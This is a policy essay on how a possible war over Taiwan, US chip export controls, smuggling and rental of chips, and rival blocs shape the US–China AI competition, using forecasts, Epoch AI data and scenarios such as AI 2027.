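Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China has committed itself to making its own chips while the West relies on Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, and Bloomberg Economics also estimates that China would lose more. But these estimates cover whole economies, and Chinese factories put huge numbers of foreign chips into phones, cars and machines, so China could suffer the deeper recession and still gain ground in AI.

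For AI alone, the effect of a Taiwan war looks different depending on whether one compares the chips each country has or the chips it can still make. Epoch AI finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. China is slowly catching up in production. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

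In an invented example, the United States starts with 72 units of chips and China with 10, and no chips wear out. China's own factories add 5 units in the first year and double their output every year after that. If the United States gets no new chips, China has 25 units after two years, 45 after three and 85 after four, so it takes the lead in the fourth year. If American factories add as many units as Chinese ones, China stays 62 units behind. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right about a long war in which Arizona's factories produce little, but the United States keeps its lead if the war is short or those factories do well.

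*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reaches a similar view, with some complications. Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, so China would also lose supplies. If both sides attacked each other's chip factories, the larger American stock of chips would matter more. But a settlement could help China, because the United States might loosen its export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology to end a blockade, especially if American leaders didn't yet think that AI mattered much.

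### A wartime state project

A war could speed up the leading AI project even while slowing the industry as a whole. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers giving OpenBrain other companies' data centres. This would immediately give OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute, an increase that would otherwise take 16 months if its compute doubled every year. If chip supplies stopped on the same day, OpenBrain would be ahead of its peacetime path for 16 months, then fall further and further behind. It would also be using most of the compute in the United States, so the government would have to shut down many civilian AI services.

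The effect on AI development therefore depends heavily on when the war happens. If AI were still far from automating its own research, 16 months of extra compute would probably not be enough to reach that point, and the shortage that followed would delay everyone. If AI were close, a government at war might reach it sooner than in peacetime. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes the second case as involving secret Manhattan Projects, attacks on data centres and little room for safety research or coordination between the two countries.

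A delay would be hard to use under those conditions. Extra years help safety researchers only if they still have access to advanced models and enough chips to study them, and military projects would have first claim on both. Fighting would also probably end any joint work on AI safety while it lasted. Medeiros thought that a serious crisis could frighten both governments into restraint, so some cooperation might return afterwards, but the military projects begun during the war would remain.

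### Two written war branches

In *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, the wars over Ukraine and Iran merge with a war over Taiwan. China wins control of the island, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and China leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. In the invented example above, China gets ahead that fast only if the United States receives almost no new chips. One commenter points out that if the war left OpenBrain and DeepCent with similar amounts of compute, neither would have the kind of lead that OpenBrain gives up to deal with a misaligned AI in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.

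*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, written in 2025 as a reply to *AI 2027*, has China invade late in 2026, which hasn't happened. The United States stays out, and TSMC's engineers wreck their own factory to keep China from using it. The United States and China both rush to build a replacement, which will take more than four years. The American president limits how many chips OpenBrain may use, while Beijing pools all the chips it has. China's best model triples the speed of its research, but by the end of 2027 progress is very slow on both sides, and safety campaigners hope to persuade the two leaders to limit new chip factories. The story probably exaggerates the shortage, because it leaves out Arizona, where TSMC was already making advanced chips in 2025.

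The United States stays out of that war partly because it no longer buys most of its chips from Taiwan, so few politicians care enough about the island to fight for it. Each new chip factory in Arizona would make a war less damaging to American AI. If real politicians reason the same way, it would also make the United States less likely to defend Taiwan.

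## Taiwan conflict forecasts and how to weight scenarios with them

The weight given to a war branch should match the probability of war, and published estimates for Taiwan range from 1 to 70 per cent. Most of that spread arises because the forecasts cover different events (an invasion, a blockade or a single exchange of fire) over periods ranging from six months to nine years.

### From a forecast to a yearly risk

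*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates into one figure for each date. In November 2025, the combined probability of an invasion by 2028 was 10 per cent. Metaculus settled the 2025 part of the question on 1 January 2025, so "by 2028" means before 2028 begins.

On Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 11 cents implies a chance of about 11 per cent. Unpaid members of the public answered Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025). RAND also runs a forecasting site, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose *Forecasted Questions* (2025) includes a question on Taiwan.

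If the risk of war is the same every year, r, then the chance of war within n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, because peace has to hold every year. A risk of 3 per cent a year gives 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent, over five years. Adding the yearly risks instead gives 15 per cent, and the error grows with time (30 per cent instead of 26 over ten years). Conversely, a forecast P for a period of n years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The last column of the table gives the approximate yearly risk for each forecast.

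| Event | Source and date of estimate | Window ends | Chance | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades, blockades or attacks the main island | RAND Forecasting Initiative, Nov 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2030 | 13% | 3% |
| Full-scale invasion | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Blockade | Polymarket, June 2026 | End of 2026 | 6.5% | 11% |
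| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2035 | 70% | 12% |
| Chinese and Taiwanese forces clash, with any use of force | Polymarket, May 2026 | End of 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Clash that kills at least two people | Good Judgment Open, Jan 2026 | Before 1 Oct 2026 | 16% | 22% |
| Taiwan accuses China of landing troops on the Pratas Islands | Good Judgment Open, March 2026 | Before 2027 | 23% | 28% |
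| Taiwan accuses China of flying military aircraft over the main island or its waters | Good Judgment Open, March 2026 | Before 1 Dec 2026 | 70% | 80% |

The three blockade forecasts, at 6.5, 40 and 70 per cent, differ mainly because they cover different periods. Each implies a risk of 11 or 12 per cent a year, although two separate crowds produced them seven months apart. Most of the remaining difference among the Taiwan forecasts, once expressed as annual risks, is between types of event. The risk is about 5 per cent a year for an invasion, more than twice that for a blockade, and higher still for a clash.

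Some of these forecasts seem inconsistent because their definitions differ. Good Judgment Open's probability of a lethal clash is higher than Polymarket's probability of any clash, but Good Judgment Open also counts militia and law enforcement, such as coast guards, while Polymarket counts only military forces. Polymarket's blockade contract excludes incidents confined to small islands. It also excludes the inspection of a single ship, unless the inspection is part of an enforced pattern that denies access. A limited quarantine might therefore not count.

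RAND's and Polymarket's forecasts really do disagree. RAND's forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of an invasion, a blockade or any other attack on Taiwan's main island within six months. Polymarket's traders later gave a 6.5 per cent chance of a blockade alone over about seven months. Traders probably overprice unlikely events, because betting against such events ties up money for a small return.

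Prediction market prices can also swing without any obvious change in the Taiwan Strait. The Prediction Report (2025) recorded that Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2026 reached 44 per cent on 24 July 2025, then fell to 17 per cent within months. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at only 20 per cent, although their window was a year longer.

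The yearly figures assume that the risk stays constant, which forecasters often don't believe. Solflare's *Will the US issue a Level 4 travel advisory for Taiwan?* lists prices for five contracts with different deadlines, each of which pays out if the State Department tells Americans not to travel to Taiwan. In May 2026 the prices were 4 per cent for an advisory before July 2026, 15 per cent before 2027, 36 per cent before 2028, 46 per cent before 2029 and 50 per cent before 2030.

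These prices imply a risk of (0.36 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 25 per cent, during 2027 if nothing happens earlier. The same calculation gives 16 per cent for 2028 and 7 per cent for 2029. These are not probabilities of war, because an epidemic or an earthquake could also prompt such a warning. But they suggest that traders saw 2027 as the most dangerous year, which extending a six-month forecast over a decade would miss.

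### Expert surveys and intelligence assessments

Surveys of specialists are harder to use, because few ask for a probability. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, questioned 79 former US officials and China specialists for CSIS in December 2025. Some 41 per cent thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan was higher for the next three years than it had been a year earlier, 24 per cent thought it lower, and 35 per cent saw no change. The 41 per cent would include both an expert who moved from 1 to 2 per cent and one who moved from 10 to 30. So the survey is evidence about whether the risk has risen or fallen, but not about how large it is.

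In an earlier CSIS survey of 87 American and Taiwanese experts, most expected a Taiwan Strait crisis in 2024, probably a blockade or quarantine, according to The Hill's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait likely in 2024, experts say*. But the experts thought an invasion was unlikely within five years, according to Radio Free Asia's *China unlikely to invade Taiwan in next 5 years*. Lin and colleagues reported that most also doubted that recent efforts to manage US–China tension had changed the likelihood of a crisis.

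*Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) found a similar contrast across forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. Many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, but forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low.

US intelligence agencies publish judgements without percentages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) assessed in March that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It added that Chinese officials think an amphibious invasion would have a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

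Three months earlier the Pentagon had told Congress that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The two judgements are compatible, because the Pentagon was describing what China's forces could do and the intelligence agencies were describing what its leaders plan. Commentators had often confused the two. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), notes that the March assessment contradicts a widespread reading of remarks by the former CIA director William Burns. Yang, reporting for CNN, contrasts it with Admiral Philip Davidson's 2021 warning that China might move against Taiwan by 2027.

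The Washington Times (2026) quotes China experts who consider the new assessment faulty. Analysts also draw opposite conclusions from the purges in China's military. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that an attack is unlikely while only two men run the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. It also raises the possibility that Xi removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible. In Lin and colleagues' survey, only 13 per cent of experts thought the purges would keep China from using significant force in the next two years, but they answered before Zhang's removal.

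These sources also influence one another. Polymarket's summary of its blockade contract cites the March assessment as a reason for the low price. It also extends the assessment to a "full blockade" in 2027, although the assessment's judgement about 2027 concerns only an invasion. Averaging the markets with the official view would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

### The track record

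Forecasts of rare events take a long time to test. Metaculus forecasters scored 90.6 points on whether China would invade Taiwan before 2025, which resolved "no". On that scale, a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect certainty scores 100, so their score corresponds to an average forecast of roughly 6 per cent for an invasion. A constant forecast of 1 per cent would have scored higher, but both forecasts made an invasion unlikely. Even ten years without an invasion would be weak evidence, because that would have a 90 per cent chance of happening if the true risk were 1 per cent a year and a 74 per cent chance if it were 3 per cent.

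The experts who expected a crisis in 2024 are also hard to grade, because whether one happened depends on the definition. China held large exercises around Taiwan that year, as it does most years, but didn't blockade the island.

Forecasters have done better when they could see preparations. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, with Russian troops already massed at the border, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would take new Ukrainian territory by force that year at 65 per cent, and the figure was rising. A similar build-up opposite Taiwan would probably raise the forecasts within weeks. A low forecast for the next six months largely reflects the lack of a visible build-up so far.

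Expertise gives only limited help with longer-range forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, and a forecast about Taiwan is more like a forecast of border changes.

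Prediction market prices may reflect inside information. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis 2026) reports that large long-shot bets on military events on Polymarket win 52 per cent of the time. If the prices were right and nobody had special knowledge, long shots would mostly lose, so some bettors may have seen classified plans. This is a reason to take sudden large bets seriously, though probably a weaker one for Taiwan, because few people who know Xi's plans are likely to trade on an American website. In 2025 one trader reportedly staked $120,000 on an invasion by the end of 2026, for a payout of $1.5 million, and with less than four weeks left that bet looks lost.

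### The chance of war before an AI milestone

A scenario writer usually needs to know the chance that war would come before a particular step in AI, such as the full automation of AI research, and not only the yearly risk. That chance depends heavily on how far away the step is. At an illustrative yearly risk of 3 per cent, it is 6 per cent if the step is two years away and 46 per cent if it is twenty.

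Nobody knows when the milestone will arrive, so the calculation has to cover several dates. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in two years, 40 per cent in five and 30 per cent in ten. The chance that war comes first is the average of the chances of war within two, five and ten years, weighted by how likely each date is. If the risk of war is a constant 3 per cent a year, this is 0.3 × 5.9 + 0.4 × 14.1 + 0.3 × 26.3, or about 15 per cent.

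| Illustrative case | Chance of the case | War first, at 3% a year in every case | War first, if the yearly risk depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone in 2 years | 30% | 5.9% | 15.4% (8% a year) |
| Milestone in 5 years | 40% | 14.1% | 14.1% (3% a year) |
| Milestone in 10 years | 30% | 26.3% | 18.3% (2% a year) |
| Weighted average | | 15.3% | 15.7% |

Using the constant rate means treating war and AI progress as independent, which they almost certainly aren't. Fast progress could raise the risk of war by frightening the country that is behind, as in Fearon's model of preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues add that military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. They also say AI could lower the risk, because economic growth from AI could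 ease tensions and AI could help monitor arms control agreements. The last column of the table shows the case where the effects that raise the risk outweigh those that lower it, with a risk of 8 per cent a year if the milestone is close and 2 per cent if it is far off.

The overall chance barely changes, from 15.3 to 15.7 per cent, but the weight of particular scenarios changes a lot. For example, a scenario in which China attacks Taiwan and the milestone was only two years away has a probability of 0.3 × 15.4, or 4.6 per cent, in the last column. Treating the two as independent would mean multiplying the 30 per cent chance of fast AI by the general chance of war within two years, which is 8.2 per cent on the same assumptions (the average over all three cases). That gives 2.4 per cent, about half the right answer. The error is largest for scenarios that combine rapid progress with a great-power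 crisis, which are the ones AI writers care about most.

War also affects when AI arrives. Without a war, the illustrative timeline gives a 70 per cent chance of reaching the milestone within five years, made up of 30 per cent in the first three years and 40 per cent in the next two. Suppose that a war delays the milestone by two years because chip supplies fail. If it was due in the first three years, it still arrives within five, but if it was due in the next two, it doesn't. With a 0.859 chance of no war, the chance of reaching the milestone within five years falls to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.859, or 64 per cent. A government at war might instead speed up a nearly finished project, but that wouldn't change the 64 per cent, since such a project would arrive within five years anyway.

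The choice of event affects the overall figure more than dependence does. With the same illustrative AI dates, a constant yearly risk of 2 per cent, as implied by RAND's forecasters, gives an 11 per cent chance that the event comes first. Metaculus' 5 per cent for an invasion gives 24 per cent, and the 12 per cent for a blockade gives 47 per cent. A writer who says "war over Taiwan" without specifying the event could defend almost any of these numbers. The relevant event for AI development is one that stops chip shipments, which might include a long blockade but not a fatal collision between coast guard ships.

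### How AI forecasters treat Taiwan

Many AI forecasts don't account for a war over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, a date that many now consider far too late. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the survey's dates are conditional on no such war. An unconditional forecast based on them would need later dates to allow for the chance of war.

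*AI 2027* has no war over Taiwan in either ending, but *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* includes an invasion. One commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team either to revise its compute forecast to allow for the loss of Taiwan's chips or to publish the rules of its tabletop exercise. Another commenter expects a war to delay AI in both the US and China, because trade would stop and each side might attack the other's power grid. Delaney's three premises concern only China's reaction to American AI, so his 25 per cent estimate doesn't cover a war that starts over Taiwan's status.

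A scenario without a war can still be useful if its author says how likely the excluded war is. If the chance of an invasion is 5 per cent a year, the chance of one between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030 is about 19 per cent. The author can present a peaceful scenario for those years as conditional on peace and give it 81 per cent, before any discount for its other assumptions.

Better numbers for the dependence would have to come from conditional forecasts, which estimate the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. In June 2026, 19 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 10 per cent if China disavowed the use of force and 41 per cent if it didn't. A government willing to make that declaration would probably already have little intention of invading, so the gap doesn't mean that the declaration itself would remove three-quarters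 of the risk. A similar pair of forecasts on the chance of war with and without automated AI research would replace the 8 and 2 per cent invented above, but would need the same caution about cause and effect.

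## Export controls and the split between US and Chinese AI industries

A blockade of Taiwan would stop new chips from reaching American AI companies within weeks. Since October 2022 the United States has been trying to stop them from reaching Chinese AI companies too, though slowly and with several changes of policy. Decoupling has been messier in practice than in the scenarios, where governments mostly just tighten chip controls. Beijing, for instance, now turns away chips that Washington is willing to sell.

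### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports by requiring licences, which it can refuse. On 7 October 2022 it imposed this requirement on advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. A year later BIS (2023) tightened these rules and extended them to companies with headquarters in China, wherever their data centres were. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, from December 2024, cover more chipmaking tools, including some that foreign companies make with American technology. They also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. In its last days the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, which would have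 set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and controlled the weights of advanced closed models. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened export controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. China had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. In July it lifted the restriction. In September it extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) under the truce that followed that autumn's rare-earth crisis.

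The largest concession was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS used to presume it would deny licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is a little behind the best, but in January it began reviewing applications case by case. Sales must not delay American orders, and China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) treats this as a shift from strict exclusion to "managed access". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping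 powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if the data centre provides more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to companies with Chinese headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, which made no progress on the dispute over chip controls, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum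 Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

### China's limits on American chips

China has responded mainly by making its own chips and protecting the market for them. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. It did much the same with the H200. By August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, though Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Beijing wants the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers can grow.

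An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the 20,000 chips that arrived equal, in computing power, about 2 per cent of what Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce in 2026. The full 200,000 would have equalled nearly a quarter. James (2026) concludes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the opening came too late for Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing is pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80 per cent of demand. The market researcher TrendForce expected them to take about half of China's high-end market in 2026.

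Beijing has also responded by using American dependence on China in the same way. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors, missiles and disk drives. Since 2025 it has required export licences for several of them, which gives it much the same power over American manufacturers that BIS has over Chinese laboratories. The Shenzhen summit left that dispute open as well. Each government would probably find it hard to drop its controls while the other keeps its own.

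### How banned chips and parts still reach China

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company outside China, which orders servers as if for its own data centres and passes them to brokers. Reselling them inside China is legal. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to such a company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. ABC News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of such cases and a system that relies heavily on companies to check their own customers.

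Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. One starts with the diverted chips identified in indictments and news reports, then allows for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each seems to handle. Combined, they suggest that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows whether investigators detect a tenth of the trade or most of it. Customs data also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

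Chinese companies can also rent American chips that never enter China, which was generally legal before the November rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the total at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end matches Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Cloud companies don't publish the true figure.

The controls on chipmaking tools have fewer gaps. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and will probably not have its own until after 2030. As a result, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. For now, memory is the tighter limit on Chinese AI chip production. In 2025 Huawei's best chip contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only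 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and 750,000 use slower memory. The stockpile should run out this year.

### Models, money and researchers

Governments can also cut off finished models. American companies restrict the sale of their leading models in China, but a developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Washington accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

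In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to American models. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal cut off Anthropic's customers for 19 days and gave Chinese companies a new reason to avoid depending on American models. The November rule later removed the export classification that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, so any similar order will presumably have to rest on other legal powers.

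Cutting off investment and talent probably matters less. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, but China can replace American money with state funds more easily than it can replace a lithography machine. Chinese AI companies still have less to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The October 2022 rules stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Researchers in both countries can still read each other's published papers.

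### Compute and models compared

Epoch AI's figures show how far apart the two countries are in hardware. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five largest cloud companies) | Just over 5% (all Chinese companies) |
| AI chips in 2026 | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) |
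| The same chips in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and that share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM. The smuggling report implies that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9 per cent of the world's total. Huawei's 2026 production would increase China's stock by nearly half, but Nvidia's would more than double the world's total. Counting only these two companies' output, China's share would fall to about 6 per cent.

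The gap between the best US and Chinese models is much smaller, though measurements of it can seem contradictory. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, puts it at 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

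These figures can all be roughly right, because a few points on a benchmark may take months to gain. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the best closed models by eight points this year. That is about 5 per cent of a leading model's score, but it corresponds to four months of progress.

A new model's ranking can also overstate its capabilities. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by September. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

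### Whether the controls preserve a lead

Critics argue that the controls have created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that China's chip production sped up after the controls began, and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, which they then shared. Some had started training models on domestic chips. Researchers at IFP, a Washington think tank, reply that Huawei can't meet even domestic demand, because the controls on chipmaking tools stop it from producing at scale. They also predicted that Beijing would protect Huawei from American competition whatever exports Washington allowed.

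Later events have supported that prediction. The United States has reopened sales twice and China limited them both times, so selling more chips does not seem to weaken the drive for self-reliance. But we can't infer from this what would have happened without the 2022 controls. China's ambition to make its own chips is older than the controls, since it set up its national chip fund in 2014, but Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia's chips. The controls gave them a reason to buy from Huawei, something state plans had struggled to do.

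Both sides could be right over different periods. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The first Ascend chip with vertically stacked logic, a design meant to compensate for Huawei's older chipmaking tools, is due that year. If AI research becomes fully automated before then, the controls will have kept China short of compute when it mattered most. If full automation takes until 2040, the United States may have given up its influence over a Chinese industry that no longer needs it.

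It is harder to show that the controls have slowed Chinese models. Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, yet Chinese and US models are only months apart. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation and good engineering must each explain part of this. Compute may matter much more during an intelligence explosion than it does when comparing single models, because a country with twenty times the chips can run roughly twenty times as many AI researchers at once.

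### Two ecosystems and less visibility

A long separation would leave the US and China with different chips and software. Programmers use CUDA to write for Nvidia's chips and a less mature system, CANN, to write for Huawei's, and moving a large project from one to the other takes work. As more engineers learn CANN, Huawei's future chips become easier to sell, so the separation would be hard to reverse even if both governments changed their minds.

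It would also leave each government knowing less about the other. A chip that Nvidia sells openly to a Chinese company has a known buyer, a delivery address and usually a maintenance contract, whereas smuggled chips have false addresses and foreigners can only estimate how many chips Huawei has made. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as a lower bound because China's infrastructure is so opaque, and leaves the country out of its chart of planned data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

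The uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to matter to other states. If China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's range for smuggling would bring its total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The gap between those totals is about twice what xAI, a leading American laboratory, owned at the time. A treaty that limits chips, like the one in Plan A, would have to start from an agreed count. Under MAIM, a government unable to account for that many chips can't rule out a hidden project.

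Rented chips are a partial exception, since the owner can see who the customer is and switch the service off. The November rule forces data centres to identify their users, which gives Washington more information, but it also encourages Chinese companies to move their work onto domestic chips that Washington can't see.

Chinese AI models have stayed more visible to outsiders than Chinese hardware. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so others can test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. Beijing could stop the companies from publishing weights, especially if it came to see a model as a military asset. Foreign safety researchers would then know little about either the models or the chips.

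### Whether trade prevents war

Decoupling would also give both countries less to lose from a war. The traditional argument is that governments avoid fighting countries they trade with because both would become poorer, and the estimated losses from a Taiwan war are enormous. But Germany and Britain went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily. The political scientist Dale Copeland proposed in 1996 that expectations matter more than the current volume of trade. A country that depends on imports has a reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, and a reason to fight if it expects its rival to cut them off. By this account, a half-finished decoupling could be more dangerous than free trade or complete separation, because China would still need foreign chips and memory while expecting to lose them.

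Fearon's model also suggests that trade offers limited protection against preventive war. In the earlier invented example, war costs China 1, and China attacks if the American chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to more than 56.7 per cent. If decoupling halved the cost of war, the threshold would fall only to 56.1 per cent. A country that fears permanent decline cares little about a few lost years of trade. Trade should restrain governments more in smaller disputes, where the trade losses are large relative to the stakes.

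Interdependence does seem to have had some effect in those smaller disputes. It gave each government a way to hurt the other, and both did so in 2025, but the damage each could do also gave them a reason to accept a truce. The following year they negotiated tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods. The truce survived the November chip rule.

This balance depends on both countries staying vulnerable, and they are unlikely to end their dependence at the same pace. To do so, the United States needs new packaging plants and sources of rare earths, while China needs memory chips and lithography machines. China is more exposed to chip supply shocks and will probably remain dependent for longer. A government that expects its rival to become independent first has a reason to use its leverage while it still can.

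## Third countries and rival AI blocs

Neither the United States nor China can build advanced AI entirely from its own resources. American laboratories need processors from Taiwan, Chinese chipmakers need foreign memory, and both want customers abroad. Both governments therefore spent 2026 recruiting other countries, often called third countries, as partners. Many forecasters expect this to produce two *AI blocs*, each a group of countries that gets its chips, models and rules from one power.

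### What other countries can offer

The countries with the most bargaining power each control a step in chip-making. Taiwan makes and packages the processors, and South Korea produces most of the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japan sells tools and materials that chip factories can't easily replace. But these countries have mostly followed Washington, partly because they depend on American military protection. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the October 2022 export controls pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the rivalry against their will, and both still resist some American demands.

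DGA Group's *AI Decrypted* (2026), a consultancy's forecast for the year, cites an estimate that US companies contracted for about 9 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in 2025, while projections for 2030 run from 100 to 300 gigawatts. American projects can wait years for a grid connection, whereas the Gulf states have cheap energy, grant permits quickly and can pay from large state funds.

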